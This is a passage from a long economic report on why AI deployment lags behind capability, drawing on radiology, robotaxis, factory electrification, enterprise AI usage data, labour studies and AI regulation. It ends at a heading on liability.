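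*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of AI in this field, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice there. In the other group at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, but AI determined whether a second was needed and marked suspicious areas for them.

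| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. The difference in the last row could be chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI raised the rate in that row by more than 20%, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 18%.

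Much of the work saved was second readings of mammograms. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so an American clinic that copied the Swedish method would have few second readings to cut, though it might still find more cancers.

The trial also shows that waiting for safety evidence can delay deployment, even when the software already exists and regulation is not the obstacle. Its main result came out almost five years after the first woman enrolled, partly because cancers that screening misses can take two years to show up. A careful health service could not have known sooner that the software was safe.

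### A company that did cut its radiologists

iKang, a Chinese company that sells health check-ups, went from about 400 radiologists to 160 while still reading around 8 million images a year. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, describe how. AI marks suspicious areas on each scan, and a radiologist then reads the whole scan and decides. iKang estimates that this halved reading time, which would account for 200 of the 240 posts. The company also moved most reading from its 150-odd branches to 16 regional centres, where it kept mainly its more experienced radiologists and paid them bonuses for extra work. It began the pilot in 2021 and reached every branch in 2025.

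This is a single case and the figures come from the company, but it weakens the argument that rules requiring a doctor's final read protect American radiologists' jobs. iKang's radiologists also read every scan, so the Medicare rule would allow much the same arrangement. The nature of the work probably matters more. iKang's radiologists did little besides reading scans, its customers were mostly having routine check-ups, and one owner could reorganise the whole chain. The United States had 4,313 separate practices with radiologists in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024), and many of them have more scans than they can easily handle.

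In the first years after 2016, software could handle only a few kinds of scan, which probably explains most of the delay in that period. Since then, growing demand, radiologists' duties beyond reading scans, and the rules on payment and liability have all contributed, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the delay each caused. AI reading alone has done well on stored scans. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system caught 54% of the cancers among 115,973 past British mammograms, against 44% for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. But American rules keep a doctor involved in nearly every read, so there is little evidence of how AI would perform alone in routine US practice, and Katz's claim remains largely untested.

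### The promises about driverless cars

Predictions about driving were more specific. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless car for ride-hailing services by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected most Lyft rides to be in self-driving cars by the same year. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of these predictions came true on time.

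Rodney Brooks, who has built and sold robots for decades, keeps a collection of 20 such predictions by industry executives. By his count, 18 had come due by the end of 2025 and none had come true, even late (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018, partly because the press was reporting that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). Most of his predictions give a year before which something will not happen.

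| Brooks's 2018 prediction for the United States | Not before | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in one major city | 2021 | Waymo offers a more flexible service, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis over a wider area in 10 major cities | 2025 | Waymo is in 14 cities |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Far off, but not yet due |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere the passenger likes, in one major city | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service came close by the start of 2025 |
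| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031 at the latest) | Not yet due |

Brooks did far better than the executives, but "not before" predictions are easier to get right. They are wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so a forecaster can protect a good record by choosing distant dates. Only the 2032 date looks too pessimistic. Brooks accepts that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a service that "looks and feels like this" eight years earlier. But Brooks does not count it as driverless, because the cars request help from people.

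This help is substantial. Remote staff advise cars that get stuck, and Brooks reports that people in the industry believe this happens every few miles, though the companies do not publish the rate. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests for confirmation that replies were delayed. Stationary cars blocked junctions, and the company paused the service.

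### Where driverless taxis run now

Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its largest fleets are in San Francisco, with more than 1,200 cars, and Los Angeles, with more than 900, by Bloomberg's estimates (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In late October, the company added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

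Californians took 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Human taxi drivers also drive empty between fares, but every empty mile adds to Waymo's costs.

Waymo's national fleet was about 4,000 cars in October, roughly double an estimate from August 2025 but still only about one in 65,000 US cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Meeting the first target would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

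### Cruise, the rules and the unions

Waymo's main rival was once Cruise, owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Officials were already worried about robotaxis causing traffic jams and obstructing emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). General Motors halted the service everywhere that autumn and closed it for good in December 2024.

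The accident involved several causes of delay. The car drove off with a person underneath it, which showed that it lacked a capability any taxi needs. The company then lost the regulator's trust because it was not candid, and its owner eventually stopped funding it. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand, but the suspension left the American industry dependent on very few companies. Brooks thinks that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox now matter, and that if both failed, driverless taxis would be shelved for years.

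State rules on driverless cars usually matter more than city rules. In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides at all hours across San Francisco, over city officials' objections. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. New York State has been stricter, and when New York City first let Waymo test there in 2025, a trained person had to sit behind the wheel.

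Drivers' unions have tried to make such a requirement permanent. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human operator in every heavy self-driving truck. The legislature passed both bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. California's regulations at the time did not allow heavy driverless trucks, so the bills would have changed little at first. In 2025 the union also supported a proposal in Boston to require a human operator in robotaxis. None of Waymo's 14 cities is in the north-east, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to unions, since snow and old, crowded streets also make those cities difficult for self-driving cars.

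The cities where Waymo operates give better evidence about what caused the delay. All 14 are in seven states that had allowed driverless cars in some form by 2019. Arizona welcomed them early, yet Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public there until October 2020, and then only in some suburbs of Phoenix. So although law can help explain why New York has no robotaxis, it cannot explain why Houston got them in 2026 rather than 2020. Until about 2020, the main cause was almost certainly that the technology was not capable enough.

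The six years since are harder to divide between development and deployment. Waymo was still improving the technology, and began offering freeway rides only in late 2025. It also had to buy cars, fit them with sensors, build depots and hire staff for each city. Without figures for the cost of a ride or the frequency of remote help, outsiders can't tell how much of the wait was for better software and how much for money and equipment. If the cars still need too much help to be profitable, deployment lag in the strict sense has not begun, because AI cannot yet do the work at an acceptable cost.

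### Why office software may be different

In both fields, early success in common situations was weak evidence of how systems would handle rare ones. A model that recognised pneumonia could still fail on another hospital's scans, and a car that handled ordinary traffic could still fail when a person was trapped beneath it. Because such failures can kill, regulators, insurers and the companies wanted evidence that took years to collect. Expansion also required local work, such as recalibrating models at new hospitals and setting up depots in new cities. While AI removed some work, it created more for the radiologists who check false alarms and the remote staff who rescue stuck cars.

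Much office work has none of these features. A bad first draft of a report wastes a few minutes, and the person who asked for it can usually see what is wrong. Nobody has to build a car or install a scanner, and a supplier can send an improved model to all its customers on the same day. One general-purpose model can also write, summarise and program, whereas most radiology models look for a single finding. Most office workers have no rule like the one requiring a licensed physician to do the final read. Forecasters who expect office software to take as long as driverless cars could therefore be badly wrong.

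Mousa gives content moderation as an example of similar work that is much more automated. Machines make 94% of the decisions about removing content on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Wrong decisions there usually do little harm and can be reversed, and there are too many posts for people to review them all.

But some office mistakes cause serious harm. An insurer that wrongly refuses an injured person's claim can end up in court, and the error may go unnoticed for months. Radiology may be a better guide to that kind of work than content moderation, even though the work is all done on a screen.

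## Why do organisations take years to use tools that already work?

Decades can pass between buying a tool and gaining much from it. A new tool often saves little until a firm has changed its buildings, jobs or routines to suit it. Those changes cost money and interrupt work that already runs well enough. The best-documented example is the electric motor.

### How American factories electrified

In 1990, economists were puzzled that companies had bought so many computers while productivity had hardly improved. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, published that year, the economist Paul David argued that American factories had been just as slow to gain from electricity, because most of the benefit came only after owners redesigned their factories around it.

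In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine (1983) notes in *From Shafts to Wires* that the shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop a room or even the whole factory.

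Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, but most owners initially just replaced the steam engine with a motor. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor didn't change.

Engineers later split the machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Without heavy shafts overhead, builders could put up lighter single-storey factories, and managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. Devine considers the extra output more important than the energy saved.

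The benefits came late but were large. In Devine's figures, output per hour worked in US manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% over the next ten years. Factories in 1929 made 64% more than in 1919 with 5% fewer hours worked. David and Wright (2003) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

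Factory owners often had good reasons to delay switching from steam to electricity. Suppose a steam-powered factory spends $10 on wages for each item it makes. An electric factory would spend only $7, but the new building and machines would add $4 per item, for a total of $11. An owner with a working steam factory would lose money by switching. Someone who needs a new factory anyway should choose electricity, because a steam factory would also cost money to build. If wages then rose by half, the cost per item would be $15 in the steam factory and $14.50 in the electric one, so replacing even a working steam factory would save money.

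David and Wright report that industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, mainly because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Power from large regional utilities had also become cheaper, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plant. These conditions help explain why factories took forty years to adopt the electric motor, so managers' slowness to understand it is only part of the explanation. If AI follows the same pattern, its deployment will depend on wages, the cost of borrowing and the age of a firm's existing systems, as well as on managers' imagination.

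### How long other technologies took

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that ships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, whereas personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another.

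Records seldom show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. Growth is steep at first and then flattens, so a country where use is still climbing steeply probably started later than one where it has levelled off. This method gave implausible or imprecise dates for about a third of the cases, and they left those out.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Digital technologies arrived fastest, while solar power and electric cars took much longer.

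| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| PCs | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lags of 41 and 45 years measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country. They aren't forecasts for AI, which by that measure has already arrived almost everywhere, since most people with internet access can use a chatbot. The lags also don't measure how much a country uses a technology once it arrives. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as rich ones after adopting them.

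The lags also start at invention, which can be long before a technology is worth using. Solar cells were far too expensive for ordinary power generation in 1954, so much of the 56 years was a wait for lower prices, which does not count as deployment lag.

The trend also cannot go on forever, as Comin and Hobijn note. If the lag kept falling by 4.3 years per decade from the 14 years for PCs, it would reach zero for technologies invented around 2006. Their findings make it reasonable to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, but we cannot tell from them how soon firms will reorganise around it.

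### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why statistics can make a successful new technology look useless at first. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology spends heavily on training, better data and new routines. These are valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count them as output. Measured productivity therefore dips while the firm is investing and rises later, forming a J on a graph.

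Imagine a firm with 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of services a year. In year 1, ten of them stop serving customers to train colleagues, organise records and redesign jobs. By year 2, the other 90 are 10% more productive. In year 3, all 100 are serving customers again, and they are 20% more productive than at the start.

| Year | Staff serving customers | Measured output | Measured output per employee | Output including the redesign work |
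|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0m | $100,000 | $10.0m |
| 1 | 90 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $10.0m |
| 2 | 90 | $9.9m | $99,000 | $10.9m |
| 3 | 100 | $12.0m | $120,000 | $12.0m |

The last column includes the redesign work at $1m a year, which is what those ten people would otherwise have produced. Anyone who looked only at measured output in year 2 would conclude that the project had achieved nothing. Measured productivity then rises by 21% in year 3, but this overstates the gain, which is only 10% once the redesign work is counted.

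A fairly small investment of time could now be hiding AI's benefits. American workers reported that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026. If their employers were putting the same number of hours into training and redesign, measured output per worker would not change.

However, a dip in productivity is not evidence that gains are coming. If the redesign in the example had failed, year 1 would have looked the same. We would expect the weak productivity figures so far whether firms were reorganising successfully or wasting their money. Finding out which is happening requires evidence from inside firms.

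### What companies do with AI

In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that organisations buy for their staff. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, which sells it, and the other two were paid contractors. Total use, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Use by organisations that were already customers in June 2025 grew about fourfold, so roughly half of the total growth came from existing customers using it more.

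This fits the idea that organisations keep finding uses for a tool after they buy it, but the timing suggests another cause as well. Use accelerated among old and new customers alike in early 2026. If learning from experience alone explained this, organisations that signed up in 2024 should have sped up before those that signed up in 2025. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something was affecting customers in general. An improved product is the obvious candidate, in which case some organisations were waiting for better software rather than struggling to reorganise. Tokens are also a poor measure of value, because a model that gives longer answers produces more of them without necessarily being more helpful.

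Among American public companies, early customers were much bigger than the rest. The median customer had 2,934 employees and $2.3bn in revenue, against 424 employees and $210m for companies without an account. Companies that had spent more per employee on management, sales and administration by 2021 were also more likely to sign up, even among companies of similar size. That link was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when the researchers excluded technology and research-heavy industries. It still fits the history of electrification and the quick rollout at the insurer Travelers, which had spent years preparing its systems.

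The researchers also studied who used ChatGPT six months after each organisation adopted it, in a sample of 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations. At the average organisation, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users and early-career staff about 7%. But early-career users each sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same organisation. More than half of users asked for help with documentation or technical writing. These records show how people use AI in their existing jobs, but not whether organisations redesigned those jobs or produced more.

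Companies can also build AI into their own software through an API, a channel that lets one program call another. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classified how Anthropic's customers used its Claude models. Automation, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, made up 77% of business uses through the API, compared with about 50% of uses in the Claude chat app. So companies that connect AI to their systems mostly use it to carry out tasks rather than to advise staff.

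Appel and colleagues suggest that missing context is an obstacle to more complex uses of AI. To settle a disputed insurance claim, for example, a model needs the policy, the repair history and past correspondence. If these are spread across old databases and paper files, the insurer has to organise them before even an excellent model can help. Price seemed to matter less, since the most common tasks tended to cost more than rare ones. But the data covered only paying customers, so it would have missed companies that found AI too expensive to use.

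Executives report little effect from AI so far. Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These figures are the executives' impressions rather than measurements, and many firms would struggle to notice a change of 1% or 2% from a single cause.

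### Why published adoption rates differ so much

The 70% in the executive survey is more than three times the 19.8% that the US Census Bureau reported for May 2026. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million American businesses and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Its figure counts all businesses equally, and most are small.

Accurate figures for AI use can differ widely depending on what they measure. In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers, ten large firms employ 55 people each and 90 small firms employ five each. Eight of the large firms and 12 of the small ones use AI. Half of the staff in those 20 firms used AI last week, and it helped those users with a tenth of their work.

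- A survey of large firms finds that 80% use AI.
- A survey of all firms finds that 20% do.
- Half of all workers are employed by a firm that uses AI.
- A survey of workers finds that 25% used AI last week.
- AI assisted 2.5% of all work hours.

The share of work hours in which people use AI is the best guide to its effect on jobs and output, and in the United States that share is 6.3%. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in real workplaces and finds that AI raised productivity by 15–30%. A gain of that size across 6.3% of all work hours would raise total output by only about 1–2%. This helps explain why experiments show large gains from AI while national statistics show small ones.

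Even that estimate may be too high, because more than 70% of the experiments in the review tested simple, well-defined tasks, and the gains were generally lower when researchers studied AI that employers had introduced for their own reasons. The reviewers also found that traditional companies often changed little about how they organised work, even when individual employees became more productive.

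### Have young workers already lost out?

Two well-known studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether AI has already affected jobs. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect, such as accounting and software development. They then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said AI saved them about 3% of their time. But AI had made no detectable difference to earnings or hours by the end of 2024, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

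*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

Part of the conflict may come from averaging across ages. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their number falls by 13%, total employment in that occupation falls by about 1%. A study of all ages could easily miss that. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the fall in demand for novices in the United States did not appear in Denmark.

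The American decline also began surprisingly early. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and hardly any company can have reorganised around it within a year. A company can stop hiring much faster than it can reorganise, so some managers may have cut junior recruitment because they expected AI to do the work. But technology companies were also cutting back at the time, after a hiring boom during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen sharply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs within the same company, which removes the effect of company-wide cutbacks but not of a slump that hit junior programmers in particular.

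Another difficulty is that the American study rated occupations by how much of their work AI could do or was already doing elsewhere, without observing whether each employer used AI. The Danish study included questions about use, so it is the better test of the effects of deployment up to 2024, though it does not cover later effects.

In the ChatGPT Enterprise records from 2026, early-career staff are the heaviest users. This could mean that AI makes them more productive and worth hiring, or that AI does much of their job and their employers will soon need fewer of them. The high unemployment among recent American graduates in early 2026 is consistent with the second explanation, but it has several other possible causes.

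### Where AI has spread quickly

Individuals have adopted generative AI faster than they did the PC or the internet. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that almost 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the PC reached a similar share three years after its first mass-market model. According to Appel and colleagues, the PC took 20 years to reach most American homes.

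Generative AI was easier to start using than those technologies. It ran on computers and phones that people already owned, free versions were available, and anyone who could type a question could use it. Employees could try it without asking their employer. A PC cost thousands of dollars in today's money, and people had to learn how to use it.

However, the comparison counts everyone who uses the technology at all, so it is little evidence of how much their work has changed. Much like the Connecticut mill with a motor in its basement, an employee who asks ChatGPT to improve an email has adopted a new tool without changing the job around it.

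AI use has gone further in programming than in most other work. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations with Claude in August 2025. Over the previous eight months, the share of conversations in which people asked it to write new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share in which they asked it to fix errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Across all subjects, the share of conversations in which people handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39%.

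Several features of programming probably explain this. The material is already text on a computer, often with the whole project in one place, so a model can find the context it needs. Automatic tests can show within minutes whether new code works, and a programmer can undo a bad change. Programmers are also used to choosing and installing their own tools. Few other office jobs have all of these features. For example, a claims handler can't run a test to check whether a settlement was fair.

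Even in software, though, how a team is organised affects what it gains from AI. Contributors to open-source projects largely decide for themselves what to work on. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe such projects in which developers with AI spent less time on coordination and more on writing code.

The market for freelance work changed even faster. According to the same review, demand on online platforms for freelance skills that AI could easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20–50%. Someone who used to pay a freelancer for translations can switch to AI without reorganising anything. A company with its own translation department would have to change contracts, budgets and people's jobs to make the same saving.

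New companies can also avoid much of the delay, just as someone building a first factory in 1920 had no steam engine to write off. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning that found start-ups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms, with fewer layers of management and a higher share of engineers. This is compatible with Chatterji and colleagues' finding that large companies adopt first, because that finding covers only public companies, and the largest of those used ChatGPT less per employee.

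If existing companies reorganise slowly, AI's effect on an industry will depend partly on how easily new companies can take their customers. New companies could do this quickly in software, where a few people can start selling a product within weeks. They would take much longer in insurance, where they need a licence and enough capital to pay claims.

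## How much do laws, licences and liability slow deployment?

Legal barriers to using AI are strong in medicine and a few other fields, but weak or absent in most work. They can keep a person in a job that software could do, but they explain little of why AI assists so few work hours across the economy. Rules for companies that build AI models can delay a model's release, while rules on using AI can delay a particular use, such as diagnosing patients, for years after the model exists.

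### State laws for AI developers

Three US states have passed laws for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

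New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

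None of these duties, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident, requires a developer to get official permission before releasing a model, and a hospital or insurer that buys the model has nothing to file. The laws could still cause some delay indirectly. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that has promised to withhold a model until it passes certain tests now has a legal reason to keep that promise. But the leading Californian companies released stronger models throughout 2026, so any delay was probably short.

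### Licences and human decisions

Licensing rules restrict who may practise medicine and law. In the United States, a company generally needs a licensed professional to represent clients in court or prescribe drugs. Those professionals may still use AI. For example, a lawyer can have software draft a contract, as long as the lawyer takes responsibility for the result.

Other laws require a person to make certain decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from relying on AI alone to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, and requires a licensed clinician to make that decision. In the European Union (EU), Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

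These rules protect fewer jobs than they seem to. Suppose a health insurer employs 100 doctors who spend 20 minutes on each treatment request. If AI gathers the records and drafts an answer, a doctor might need only five minutes to check it. The insurer could then handle the same number of requests with 25 doctors, so the law would have saved a quarter of the jobs.

The doctors may also check less carefully than lawmakers hoped. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds, the rule adds little delay or safety.

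### How long medical approval takes

AI software that counts as a medical device needs FDA authorisation before it can be sold in the United States. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes three main routes. The 510(k) route is for devices that match one already on sale, and De Novo is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide evidence that the device is safe and effective.

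Two studies measured how long the FDA takes to authorize AI medical devices. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* covers 952 AI devices going back to 1995. Of these, 97% took the 510(k) route and only four needed premarket approval. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices the agency cleared in 2024.

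| Route | Median review, 1995–2024 | Median review, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 134 days | 151 days |
| De Novo | 264 days | 372 days |
| Premarket approval | 349 days | No figure |

The median review time for all devices in 2024 was 162 days, with individual reviews taking from 23 to 887 days. Applications often rest on little evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 cleared AI devices and found a randomised trial reported for only six, and no details of any study for 323.

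The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes a much longer delay. It says that health care AI that matches human accuracy in research settings often needs three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. Its only source for this is *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, a 2022 Brookings Institution article by the economists Goldfarb and Teodoridis. That article doesn't contain the figure, though it does say that innovations "can take years" to get through approval. Its own data are about job advertisements.

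Three to five years is still plausible, because the Swedish mammography trial alone took almost five years. But the figure is a guess, and forecasts should not treat it as a measurement.

If the estimated delay of three to five years is roughly right, an FDA review of 162 days accounts for only 9–15% of it. The review time understates the effect of the rules, because it leaves out the months or years that a maker spends preparing an application and the products that companies never submit because approval would cost too much. Even so, connecting software to hospital systems and training staff probably take up much of the remaining time, and both would take time even without a regulator.

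### Europe has postponed its strictest rules

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit, and pricing life or health insurance. Companies that supply AI for these uses will have to manage its risks, document how it works, keep records and make human oversight possible. Handling claims for car damage isn't listed as high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to the hypothetical insurer with 600 claims handlers.

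The duties for most high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, records that the European Commission requested standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

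Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on some practices and duties for makers of general-purpose models. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks welcomed the extra time for high-risk systems. Since August, however, banks have had to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real", because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding and the EU has only bought time.

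The high-risk duties have not yet applied, so they can't have directly slowed any company in Europe. They may have slowed some indirectly. For example, a bank might put off buying credit-scoring software until it knows which standard the software must meet. But the Act also gives companies a reason to hurry, because it largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market at the deadline, unless their makers later change the design significantly. There is little evidence on which effect is larger.

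### What happened with Epic's sepsis tool

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to American hospitals, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it within a few years. The model needed no FDA review before use, and nobody had to monitor its performance across hospitals, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

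Epic's sepsis tool did well in the company's own tests but badly in hospitals. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicted sepsis very well in old records, because doctors give antibiotics to patients they believe have sepsis, but it doesn't help detect sepsis that no doctor has noticed yet.

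The model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. Researchers commonly measure such models by how often they give a higher score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. In outside tests, Epic's first version scored from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

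Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. Its correct warnings typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors first acted on a suspected infection.

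False alarms remained common. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the first version. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, about 180 of every 10,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The new version would flag roughly 540 of the 10,000, including about 110 with sepsis, and would miss about 70 patients who had it. The right alarm setting also ranged from a score of 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

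This case is good evidence for testing software at each hospital before relying on it, which takes time. It is weaker evidence for FDA review, since the agency clears many devices without a randomised trial and might have cleared this one too. It also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety concerns, often enforced through regulation, already strongly limit how fast AI is adopted for high-stakes uses. Epic's first version reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had established whether it worked. In August 2025, three years after Epic replaced that version, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it.

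### Who pays when AI makes a mistake

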